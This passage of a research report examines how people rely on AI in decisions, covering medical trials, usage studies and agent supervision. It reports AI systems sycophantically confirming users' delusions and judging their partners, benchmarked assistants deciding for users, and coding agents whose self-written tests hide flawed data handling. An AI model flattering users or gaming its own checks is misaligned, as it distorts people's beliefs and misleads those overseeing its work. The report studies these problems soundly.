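Tian and colleagues describe the system as highly effective at reducing overreliance, but it also increased underreliance and did not reliably change accuracy compared with any other group. The AI was right about 80% of the houses, so over ten houses a participant with the questioning system adopted about 0.25 fewer wrong AI answers and 0.63 fewer right ones, which looks much like general distrust.

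The word "overreliance" is also doubtful. People who used the questioning system never saw the AI's prediction, so the 54% measures how often they chose the same wrong category as the AI, which they may have done on their own. The comparison would mean more with the same figure for people who had no AI, but Tian and colleagues compared only the AI-assisted groups on this measure.

Participants who used the system reported more mental effort, and it didn't reliably improve their judgement when they later assessed houses without help. Of the 102 who gave a usable answer, 75 would have preferred plain recommendations. Some complained of too much information, or of doubting themselves more. The 22 who preferred the questions often mentioned keeping control of the decision. The reduction in shared errors appeared mainly among people who knew something about the housing market, were very familiar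 with AI or had a degree. As with cognitive forcing, people seem to need some knowledge of the subject before a prompt to think helps them much.

A designer also has to decide what to ask. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025) propose ten types of question in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*. Several are about the evidence: whether the case data are complete and relevant, whether the system learned from similar cases, and whether the recommendation follows from the facts. Others are about alternatives, consequences, the decision-maker's own assumptions and the wishes of the people affected. The rest are about smaller changes that might make a better outcome possible, and the thresholds at which the system's recommendation would change. The director's page and a half contained almost nothing about the wishes of the people affected.

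Five researchers, including a surgeon and a primary school teacher, gave informal feedback and thought the question types were relevant to their fields. The study left testing the questions' effect on decisions for later work. In *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026) then built a prototype for decisions about treating chronic low back pain, modelled on a tool already in clinical use. It generates most of its questions from the patient's data and the tool's predictions. One question asks when an earlier operation took place and where on the spine, because the tool records the operation but not its date, and an operation from 20 years ago may hardly matter.

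The six spine specialists who tried it thought the questions would do little for their own decisions. They already considered some of the factors routinely and thought others unimportant. But they thought the questions could be useful as reminders at the end of a long day, and for novices who might otherwise simply follow the prediction. In their view, a good question fits the case, goes beyond routine reasoning, leads to something the clinician can do, comes at the right moment and doesn't demand too much.

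Another of the prototype's questions shows a risk in asking what would change a conclusion. The question is whether the patient's expectation of recovery could change from "no" to "yes", and it includes the prediction that this would raise surgery's effectiveness from 23% to 46%. The tool's prediction changes because a different answer is entered in a form, but persuading a patient to be optimistic might not change the outcome of the operation at all. People may also have to check the questions they receive from an AI, because when the team had a language model write some, a few mentioned factors, such as haemoglobin levels, that were not in the patient data.

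### Tested and recommended procedures

| Procedure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Turn an assertion into a question | Dubois and colleagues found less sycophancy in three models, without testing users |
| Name the options side by side | Parikh found less agreement with the user's pick, again without testing users |
| Write down your reasons and have a system examine them | Mixed results with users: slightly better portfolios with ExtendAI, no reliable gain in accuracy on house prices |
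| Ask the opposite question | Parikh used mirrored questions to measure models, not to help people decide |
| Work through the ten types of question | A recommendation, with mostly lukewarm reactions from six clinicians to a prototype |
| Split the question into parts, or ask what would change the conclusion | Recommendations that rest mainly on reasoning |

The procedures in the last three rows may still be worth using. Asking the opposite question takes a minute, and the director can see whether the recommendation flips. But before making any of them compulsory, an office would need to know whether its staff decide better with them.

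### Rewording until the model agrees

The features that make reformulation useful also make it easy to abuse. Suppose the director privately wants to keep the hospital open, but the model's output favors closure. She adds a sentence about the hospital's history, then one about the nurses, then asks whether keeping it open might be reasonable. On the fifth try she gets the answer she wanted and puts it in the memo. This answer-shopping looks like diligence to an outside observer.

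Suppose that the model supports keeping the hospital 70% of the time if that is the best option and 30% of the time if it isn't, and that each rewording produces an independent reply. If she asks once and the model supports her, the chance that she is right rises from 50% to 70%. But if she is willing to try up to five times, she will get a supporting reply 99.8% of the time when she is right and 83% of the time when she is wrong. The board, which knows only that a model supported her, should therefore raise the chance from 50% to just 55%. If the board could see all five replies, four against her and one in favour, the chance would fall to 7%. The 7% figure is too precise, because five replies from one model share many of its errors, but hiding the first four clearly reverses what the evidence suggests.

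She may also be making agreement more likely with each attempt, since her rewordings increasingly reveal what she wants.

The first reply might wrongly assume that the pass stays open all winter, and she would be right to correct it, so a ban on rewording after an unwelcome answer would be too strict. The test is whether she would have made the same change after an answer she liked. This suggests a rule that people reword a question only to fix something they can name, such as a wrong fact, a loaded phrase or a missing option. Under this rule, they also make the same fix to the opposite question and keep every answer. A correction about the icy pass satisfies the rule, but a sentence about how much the nurses love the hospital probably doesn't, unless she also adds what the county could do for patients with $3.5 million.

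She can make the rule harder to evade by writing down, before she starts, the wordings she will use and what result would change her mind. Researchers such as Shaw and Nave preregister their analyses for much the same reason. Their evidence doesn't show that the rule works, though, and someone determined to get a particular answer could still choose the facts to suit it. Attaching all the replies to the memo would at least let the board see the attempts.

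If the replies still disagree after fair rewording, a sixth version of the question is unlikely to settle the matter. The director should look for where the replies differ. If they differ on the length of the winter delay, she needs the ambulance logs. If they agree on the delay but differ on whether it is acceptable, the county board has to make that value judgement.

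## Records, interviews and surveys of everyday use

Unlike the experiments, records of everyday use show what people ask about their own problems, and whether they argue with a reply, copy it or come back to ask for more. But someone reading only the health director's conversation couldn't tell that 11 minutes was the wrong figure.

### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. The study looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions go against their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could mislead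 them about what lives there, pressure them into putting economic needs first when they otherwise wouldn't, or draft a public comment that misstates their position, which they submit because they are short of time. The director's memo could have gone wrong in all of these ways.

The researchers could rarely tell someone's values from a transcript, so they mostly measured a conversation's potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions. To protect privacy, they had language models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study, and those for moderate potential are approximate.

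| Potential distortion | Moderate | Rate | Severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI backs questionable beliefs or lets misperceptions stand | 1 in 245 | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | 1 in 210 | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | 1 in 113 | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

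The severe rates are the study's headline result, but the moderate rates are more relevant to decision agency. The director handed over a single decision. A whole county depends on that decision, but it would rate as moderate at most because the severe level for actions requires many decisions. The scale measures how much of their life a person has handed over, and gives little weight to the stakes of any one decision.

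The severe rates are also uncertain. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases. Severe cases are also so rare that a few false alarms could make up most of the severe ratings. If the model rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about two thirds of the 1 in 1,300. The screening step, however, lowered the rates by missing a little over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

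Disempowerment potential varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion (Anthropic's chart shows about 9.5%), as did roughly 5% of those about health or society and culture. The chart shows about 3% for legal and government matters, where the director's question would probably fall, and almost none for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. A programmer who accepts faulty code unread has overrelied on the model but hasn't handed over a value judgement, so this scale would hardly register it. The low figure for software therefore doesn't show that programmers check their code.

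When users' beliefs were at risk, the usual cause was sycophancy, not invented facts. Users most often wanted to know what another person was thinking or feeling, and Claude confirmed their suspicions. In some severe cases, it told people they were under surveillance, using words such as "CONFIRMED". In cases involving value judgements, it called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". In cases involving actions, it wrote complete romantic messages for users to send, sometimes advising them to wait three or four hours first.

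Users had usually asked for all this, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I say?", and they seldom pushed back. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, which fits the view that a decision to delegate can be one's own. But some people came to see the actions they had delegated as not their own. In one group of about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached and often regretted it at once, typically with remarks such as "It wasn't me."

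Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action appeared in 0.018%. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements. These figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to return to tell the chatbot, and someone whose values have shifted may not notice.

### From a rate to a number of people

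A low rate can still mean many conversations when a chatbot is widely used. Sharma and colleagues estimate that, at a rate of 1 in 1,300, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. If a billion people each had one conversation a week, there would be about 760,000 such conversations a week.

That is a count of conversations, and the number of people could be very different. Over a year, 760,000 conversations a week would involve 760,000 people if the same users came back every week, and almost 40 million if each conversation involved a different person. The study examined each conversation separately, so it doesn't show which is closer. The difference matters for prevention, because a small group of people in repeated trouble needs different help from a large group who each have one bad conversation. About one conversation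 in 300 showed a user in a severely vulnerable state, such as an acute crisis. Distortion was more common in these conversations, which suggests that it is at least somewhat concentrated among certain users.

The calculation also assumes that other assistants behave like Claude and attract similar users. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies.

### Why users rate these conversations highly

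Claude's users can give a conversation a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average. This held whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had actually been distorted. The method partly explains this, because the researchers counted expressions of regret among those signs. More troubling, people who had apparently adopted a false belief, and sometimes acted on it, still rated the conversation above average. A false belief can feel exactly like a true one, so the person who holds it may not get the feedback that comes with regretting a message.

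Developers train models partly on human preferences, so high ratings for disempowering replies could teach a model to produce more of them. The researchers tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer and that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall. Training with such a model might not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

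In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. People may have grown more comfortable asking about personal matters, or complaints about models' basic mistakes may have become a smaller part of the sample as those mistakes became rarer.

### Delegating without letting go

While the disempowerment study looked for problems, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab asked more generally how people and Claude divide the work. The lab was one of three outside groups that each analysed roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic says it could review the groups' findings for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and tips for misuse, but otherwise had no say in them.

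The lab found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves. But in nearly three quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted its output instead of using it word for word.

This is the best evidence from real use that people keep some control over the question, but it is weaker evidence that they check the answer. The director could rewrite every sentence of the page and a half and still keep the 11-minute figure without checking it. The lab also found that even people who were directing Claude varied in how much of its output they understood.

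Many conversations went wrong at first, often because the request was unclear. The lab describes this friction as frequently productive because it led people to clarify what they wanted. These users reformulated their requests without any researcher prompting them. Reformulation is limited as a safeguard, though, because it depends on the user being annoyed by a reply that misses the point, and a fluent reply to a badly framed question causes no friction.

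These findings also depend on Claude's judgement. A researcher writes a question about the conversations, Claude answers it for each one, and the researcher sees only categories and percentages. Anthropic warns that a poorly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals.

### Signs of overreliance in clicks and keystrokes

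A transcript omits what people do outside the chat window, where they do most of their checking. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded that activity to find out which habits go with accepting errors. In their experiment, 77 participants ranked survival items for an imagined emergency, summarised an article and planned a trip with help from a chatbot whose answers contained planted errors. A browser extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses. The researchers measured overreliance by how far the errors influenced participants' final answers.

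The researchers grouped similar sequences of actions and found five patterns linked to overreliance. People who let fewer errors through tended to read the task carefully before starting. They worked more independently after checking a reply, and often edited what they pasted. People who let more errors through tended to skip the initial reading, return repeatedly to the chatbot's replies, and copy whole sections at once.

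Some participants hesitated over a wrong reply and asked the chatbot follow-up questions, but still accepted the error. Yazan and colleagues found a similar habit among people who trusted chatbots more. A long conversation is therefore poor evidence that someone checked the answer, and a manager who judged diligence by counting messages might praise the wrong people.

The patterns are correlations from one laboratory study. Participants worked against a time limit, and the researchers had told them to use the chatbot, so they may have copied more than they would at work. Copying is also harmless if the person has already checked the text. Liu and colleagues hope that software could eventually detect risky patterns during a task and interrupt only the people who show them. To use such software, an office would first have to decide whether to log its staff's keystrokes.

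### People who keep using a tool they distrust

Logs can't show why someone checked or didn't. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who worked at a large American research university. All but one used language models. Most used them for writing and summarising, and half for personal purposes such as advice. Many thought the tools were harming their writing, thinking and skills, but kept using them.

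The researchers describe a cycle that keeps people using the model despite its failures. A failure, such as an invented fact, alerts the user to a risk. The user responds by checking output more routinely, changing how they write prompts, or no longer using the model for certain tasks. They then find a reason to accept the remaining risk, for example that the task is minor, that the model saves time, or that everyone else is using it. Students who had learned English as a foreign language also argued that the model put them on an equal footing with native speakers. The next failure starts the cycle again. Some people stopped using the model once they had lost trust in it and found it too much trouble to use.

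In this account, people check because they have noticed an error. Errors they miss don't prompt checking, so their routines will reflect the mistakes that are easiest to see. A student who once caught an invented reference may check every reference from then on, but never check whether a summary left out the main objection. The experiments on feedback are consistent with this, since people became warier of a bad adviser mainly when someone showed them the right answers.

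The interviews also suggest that using AI may not be an entirely free choice, since the students worried about falling behind colleagues who used it. A student with this worry can still check an answer and rewrite a question, but may not feel able to do the work without the model. All 36 students came from one university and took part between May and September 2025, so officials or doctors with more secure jobs may feel less of this pressure.

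Interviews and surveys are limited because people can report only the checks they remember making. Anthropic surveyed its own staff, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive with it. They were experts describing their employer's product, and to judge the gain they had to guess how long the work would have taken without it. Reporting how critically they had thought about an answer would be even harder. A person who never wondered about the icy pass has no memory of failing to check it, and may honestly say they reviewed the memo with care.

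METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is trying to measure productivity without relying on self-reports. It has Claude estimate how long each task would have taken without AI, and those estimates correlated with developers' actual times in an earlier study. Nobody seems to have an equivalent measure of how much thought went into a decision.

### Whether assistants hand decisions back

Apart from users' own habits, an assistant's behaviour can make it easier or harder to hand a decision over. Sturgeon and colleagues tested assistants for this with HumanAgencyBench. For each of six behaviours, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 simulated user messages and graded them for quality, and the researchers kept a varied set of 500. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each assistant's replies out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. The scores below are averages across 25 models, as a percentage of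 the maximum.

| Behaviour | What a good reply does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for the crucial fact that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving the answer away | 33.5% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
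| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user didn't ask about | 39.6% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value instead of steering the user away from it | 42.1% |

On important decisions, the typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Average scores for handling these decisions were 59.5% for Anthropic's models, 42.5% for Google's, 30.3% for Meta's, 26.1% for OpenAI's and 17.8% for xAI's. Scores varied as widely within OpenAI, from 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave very similar scores on this behaviour, which makes it less likely that o3 favoured its own replies when marking them.

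In early trials the models consistently left decisions to the user, so the researchers made the test harder by adding reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. A low score therefore shows that an assistant decides for the user when given such reasons. The same assistant may do better with someone who simply asks for advice.

Clarifying questions matter more for the hospital. An assistant that asked about winter roads could have supplied the fact that the director forgot. Twelve of the older models scored below 10% on asking such questions, while four of the newest, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Newer models did worse on some other behaviours. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on social boundaries, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A company that did well on one behaviour also didn't necessarily do well on another. Anthropic,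 for example, had the lowest score for avoiding value manipulation. More capable models evidently don't automatically support human agency better. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the rankings may no longer hold.

HumanAgencyBench tests assistants without human users, so it can't show whether people make decisions that are more their own when an assistant scores well. An assistant that refuses to recommend anything might just send someone to a different chatbot. The director would probably gain more from a reply that set out the options and the trade-off, then gave a view if she still wanted one.

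OpenAI has since made human agency an explicit aim. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, the company reorganised its public description of how its models should behave around five values: human agency, faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", and the update adds a default to that effect.

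The Model Spec is founded on faithfulness to intent, which can conflict with agency. If the director writes "just tell me whether to close it", she is asking for a verdict, but a question about what the county values may best support her agency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, and so teach little about hard cases. He considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully follow the document. The Model Spec is therefore evidence of what the company intends, and tests such as HumanAgencyBench would be needed to show whether its models change.

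### Supervising agents

A user supervising an AI agent has far more to check than a single reply. The agent might open the ambulance logs, write and run a program to analyse them, and draft the memo, asking for approval along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews why people struggle to supervise this work. The agent's plans, reasoning and actions arrive faster than anyone can read them. Frequent approval requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own, and they don't easily switch from quick, routine judgement to careful analysis mid-task. Much of this evidence comes from older research on automation, and few studies have yet examined people supervising agents.

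One of those studies, by Dhanorkar and colleagues, looked at experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code gives the expected result. Some grew so distant from the code that they found even simple problems hard to fix.

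Both shortcuts save a lot of time, since a plan may fit on one screen while the code runs to thousands of lines. But the plan comes from the same system as the code, so reading it doesn't verify the work. Reading the plan can reveal a bad approach before the agent starts, but not whether the agent followed the plan. Tests do verify the work, though only the parts they cover.

Suppose the director's agent proposes to remove incomplete records from the ambulance logs and calculate the average extra journey time for the rest. She approves, because this is what a careful analyst would do. The tests confirm that no blank entries remain and that the arithmetic is right. But crews on the icy pass often forgot to record their arrival times, so the agent has removed most of the winter journeys from that valley, and the average comes out at 11 minutes. If the agent also wrote the tests, they probably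 rely on the same assumption that incomplete records don't matter.

The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran into the same problem with their tests. To find the missing journeys, the director would have to look at the work itself. She could pick ten January journeys from the original logs and see how many are still in the data the agent averaged.

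## Medicine and law: trials and audits of professional review

The county health director had little practice at noticing what a summary leaves out. Doctors and lawyers, by contrast, train for years to judge evidence in one field, and a bad enough mistake can end their careers. Trials in medicine show that expertise protects doctors from being misled, but much less than one might hope.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

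*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using their normal reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

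Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and doctors given partly faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with sound recommendations and 76.1% of the time with partly faulty ones.

These averages understate the effect of wrong recommendations because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the gap on the faulty cases would have been about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been nearer 40 points.

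The trial shows that doctors did much worse with bad AI advice than with good AI advice. Because it had no group without AI, it does not show that they would have done better with no advice.

Experience helps reviewers somewhat in resisting wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misrated most of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

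Sources can also mislead experts, although links helped lay people tell right answers from wrong ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 doctors who worked in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and shows the passages it used, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they could change their own answers.

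The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 right answers. In 48 decisions, the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. In 25 of these, the doctor thought that none of the passages supported CORA's answer, and kept their own in 23. In the other 23, at least one passage seemed to support CORA's answer, and the doctor kept their own in only 8. A passage could be about the right disease or drug without settling the question.

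Those numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which passages looked supportive, so doctors who were already wavering may have been more likely to see support in them.

The paper's counts also imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the doctors would have scored higher by copying it every time. Their final answers were right on about a third of the questions that CORA got wrong, and wrong on about a tenth of those it got right. By the break-even condition for a human check, reviewers with these rates would improve on a model only if it were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

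A follow-up to the Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), tested cues meant to show doctors which AI recommendations needed checking. Its 72 AI-trained participants received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other half.

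This result is promising because the light could differ between good and bad recommendations, which a general warning cannot do. But the researchers had planted the errors, so nothing would have led the three other models to make the same ones. Models may well share errors that were not planted, for example if they learned from the same outdated guideline, and then the light would stay green.

### When the model does better alone

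The strongest argument against having doctors check an AI's work is that the check has no clear purpose if it makes the result worse. This argument became prominent with a trial from late 2023, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). The trial gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

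GPT-4 is now an old model, but later trials found much the same ranking. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports on 58 doctors in Pakistan trained in AI. Those who used a language model did far better than those who didn't, but the model alone did better still. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2026), 70 clinicians and an AI assessed each case independently. The AI then wrote a synthesis of where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed.

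| Trial | Doctors with usual resources | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (medians) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | About 83% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% or 85%, depending on who went first | 90% |

In the last row, the difference between the assisted clinicians and the AI alone was not statistically reliable. Everett and colleagues' design also came closest to closing the gap. Clinicians first had to commit to their own opinion and were then shown where they and the AI disagreed, which is where a second look is most useful.

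Doctors assisted by GPT-4 did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone at deciding what to do about a patient, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions. One might expect doctors to add more to these decisions than to diagnosis, because they are less clear-cut. The result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which Goh's group tested 92 doctors on five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case.

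In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial with a much newer model. They asked 101 American generalists to write management plans for cases that family doctors had referred to specialists. Each doctor did two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tools they liked. AI improved the doctors' plans, but the leading models scored higher on their own.

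The transcripts suggest why. Doctors who used the AI exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case on average, and they often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had included every suggestion it made, their plans would have outscored both the doctors and the AI. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study lost points by accepting bad advice, so telling them to be more sceptical would help. It would not help these doctors, because they lost points by passing over good advice.

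The pattern extends beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed the differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared.

| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
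| People with AI, against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People usually did better with the AI than without it, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. In one of the underlying studies, people spotted fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 69%. When the task was identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgment. If so, professional review may stop adding much at about the time a model becomes better at the task than the professionals.

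Two things limit that conclusion. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few can have used modern chatbots. The average also combines different results for different kinds of work. Pairs did worse than the better partner when choosing among options, but slightly better when creating something such as a text or an image, though that gain could be due to chance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Among experiments in which the AI gave explanations, human–AI pairs fell 0.31 short of the better partner without this feedback and beat it by 0.30 with it. The second figure is uncertain, and none of the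 papers directly compared feedback with no feedback, but the result agrees with Jones and colleagues' experiments on feedback. Doctors don't get this feedback when a patient never returns.

### What the test cases leave out

Defenders of the human check reply that written test cases are simpler than real consultations, because they already contain the facts that someone thought relevant. In a clinic, the doctor has to get those facts from a person who may be frightened, forgetful or embarrassed, and decide which ones matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence comes from fixed written cases, with no conversation. Bean's trial with members of the public shows how much accuracy can fall when the user has to supply the facts.

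The scoring may also favour the models. Goh and colleagues' graders gave points for each supporting and opposing finding that a doctor wrote down, and the doctors were short of time. Wu and colleagues graded the plans with a program that often counted implied steps as missing. A doctor may not bother to write "come back if it gets worse", while a model can easily add ten such lines. Goh's team had also refined its own prompt for GPT-4 in advance, whereas the doctors had to make up theirs, so part of the 16-point advantage over the doctors without AI may be due to the team's prompt-writing.

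Wu and colleagues partly answered the complaint about tidiness by starting from real electronic consultations and keeping many of their distractions and gaps in context. They also made 1,000 variants of their 100 cases by changing details, such as an old illness, that specialists judged irrelevant to the recommendations. Every model did worse on these reformulated cases, which shows that the models' answers depended partly on details that should not have mattered, and real medical records are full of such details.

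So the published scores probably overstate the models' advantage in practice. Doctors may still not outperform the models on real patients, since untidy facts make the work harder for them too, and few trials have compared the two directly in a clinic. Delay can also harm patients. In Wu and colleagues' cases, doing nothing could have caused severe harm 37% of the time, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models' recommendations.

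The other reply is that accuracy does not measure responsibility. Suppose a model recommends surgery, but the patient would rather live with the pain. Someone has to find that out, decide how much weight to give it, and explain the decision if it goes badly, yet the scores above would not fall if no one did.

This is a good argument for having a responsible doctor, but a weaker one for having that doctor approve each of a model's outputs, because a doctor who signs 60 notes at the end of a shift becomes liable for decisions they didn't make. If review reduces accuracy, it should at least ensure that a person exercises real judgement, which may mean reviewing fewer outputs.

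### Dividing the work

A breast-screening trial in Sweden reduced the amount of review and improved the result. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. In the trial, image-recognition software (not a language model) first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the high-risk mammograms, and one read the rest.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women. Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the standard two readers, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload had fallen by 44%, according to ecancer's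 report on the trial (2026).

The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment also read mammograms, and wrong suggestions badly misled them. The two results are compatible because Dratsch's team deliberately made 30% of the later suggestions wrong to study the effect of errors, and a screening programme would never adopt software that failed so often. The Swedish trial also settled in advance what the software and the radiologists would each do, which only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis had done. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial doesn't show that the software could have worked alone.

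Utah is trying to reduce review gradually. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the decisions afterwards, and after that checks a weekly sample.

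If doctors find nothing wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. If they still find nothing after 500, the limit falls to about 0.6%. These limits assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only 60%, the limits are about 5% and 1%. Those rates would be alarming for a blood thinner, though they may be tolerable for an acne cream, so the short list of treatments protects patients as much as the reviewers do. The pilot began on 5 October 2026, too recently to show whether the stages work.

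Both schemes depend on doctors who can still do the work themselves. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, where software highlights possible growths on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software before and after four Polish centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

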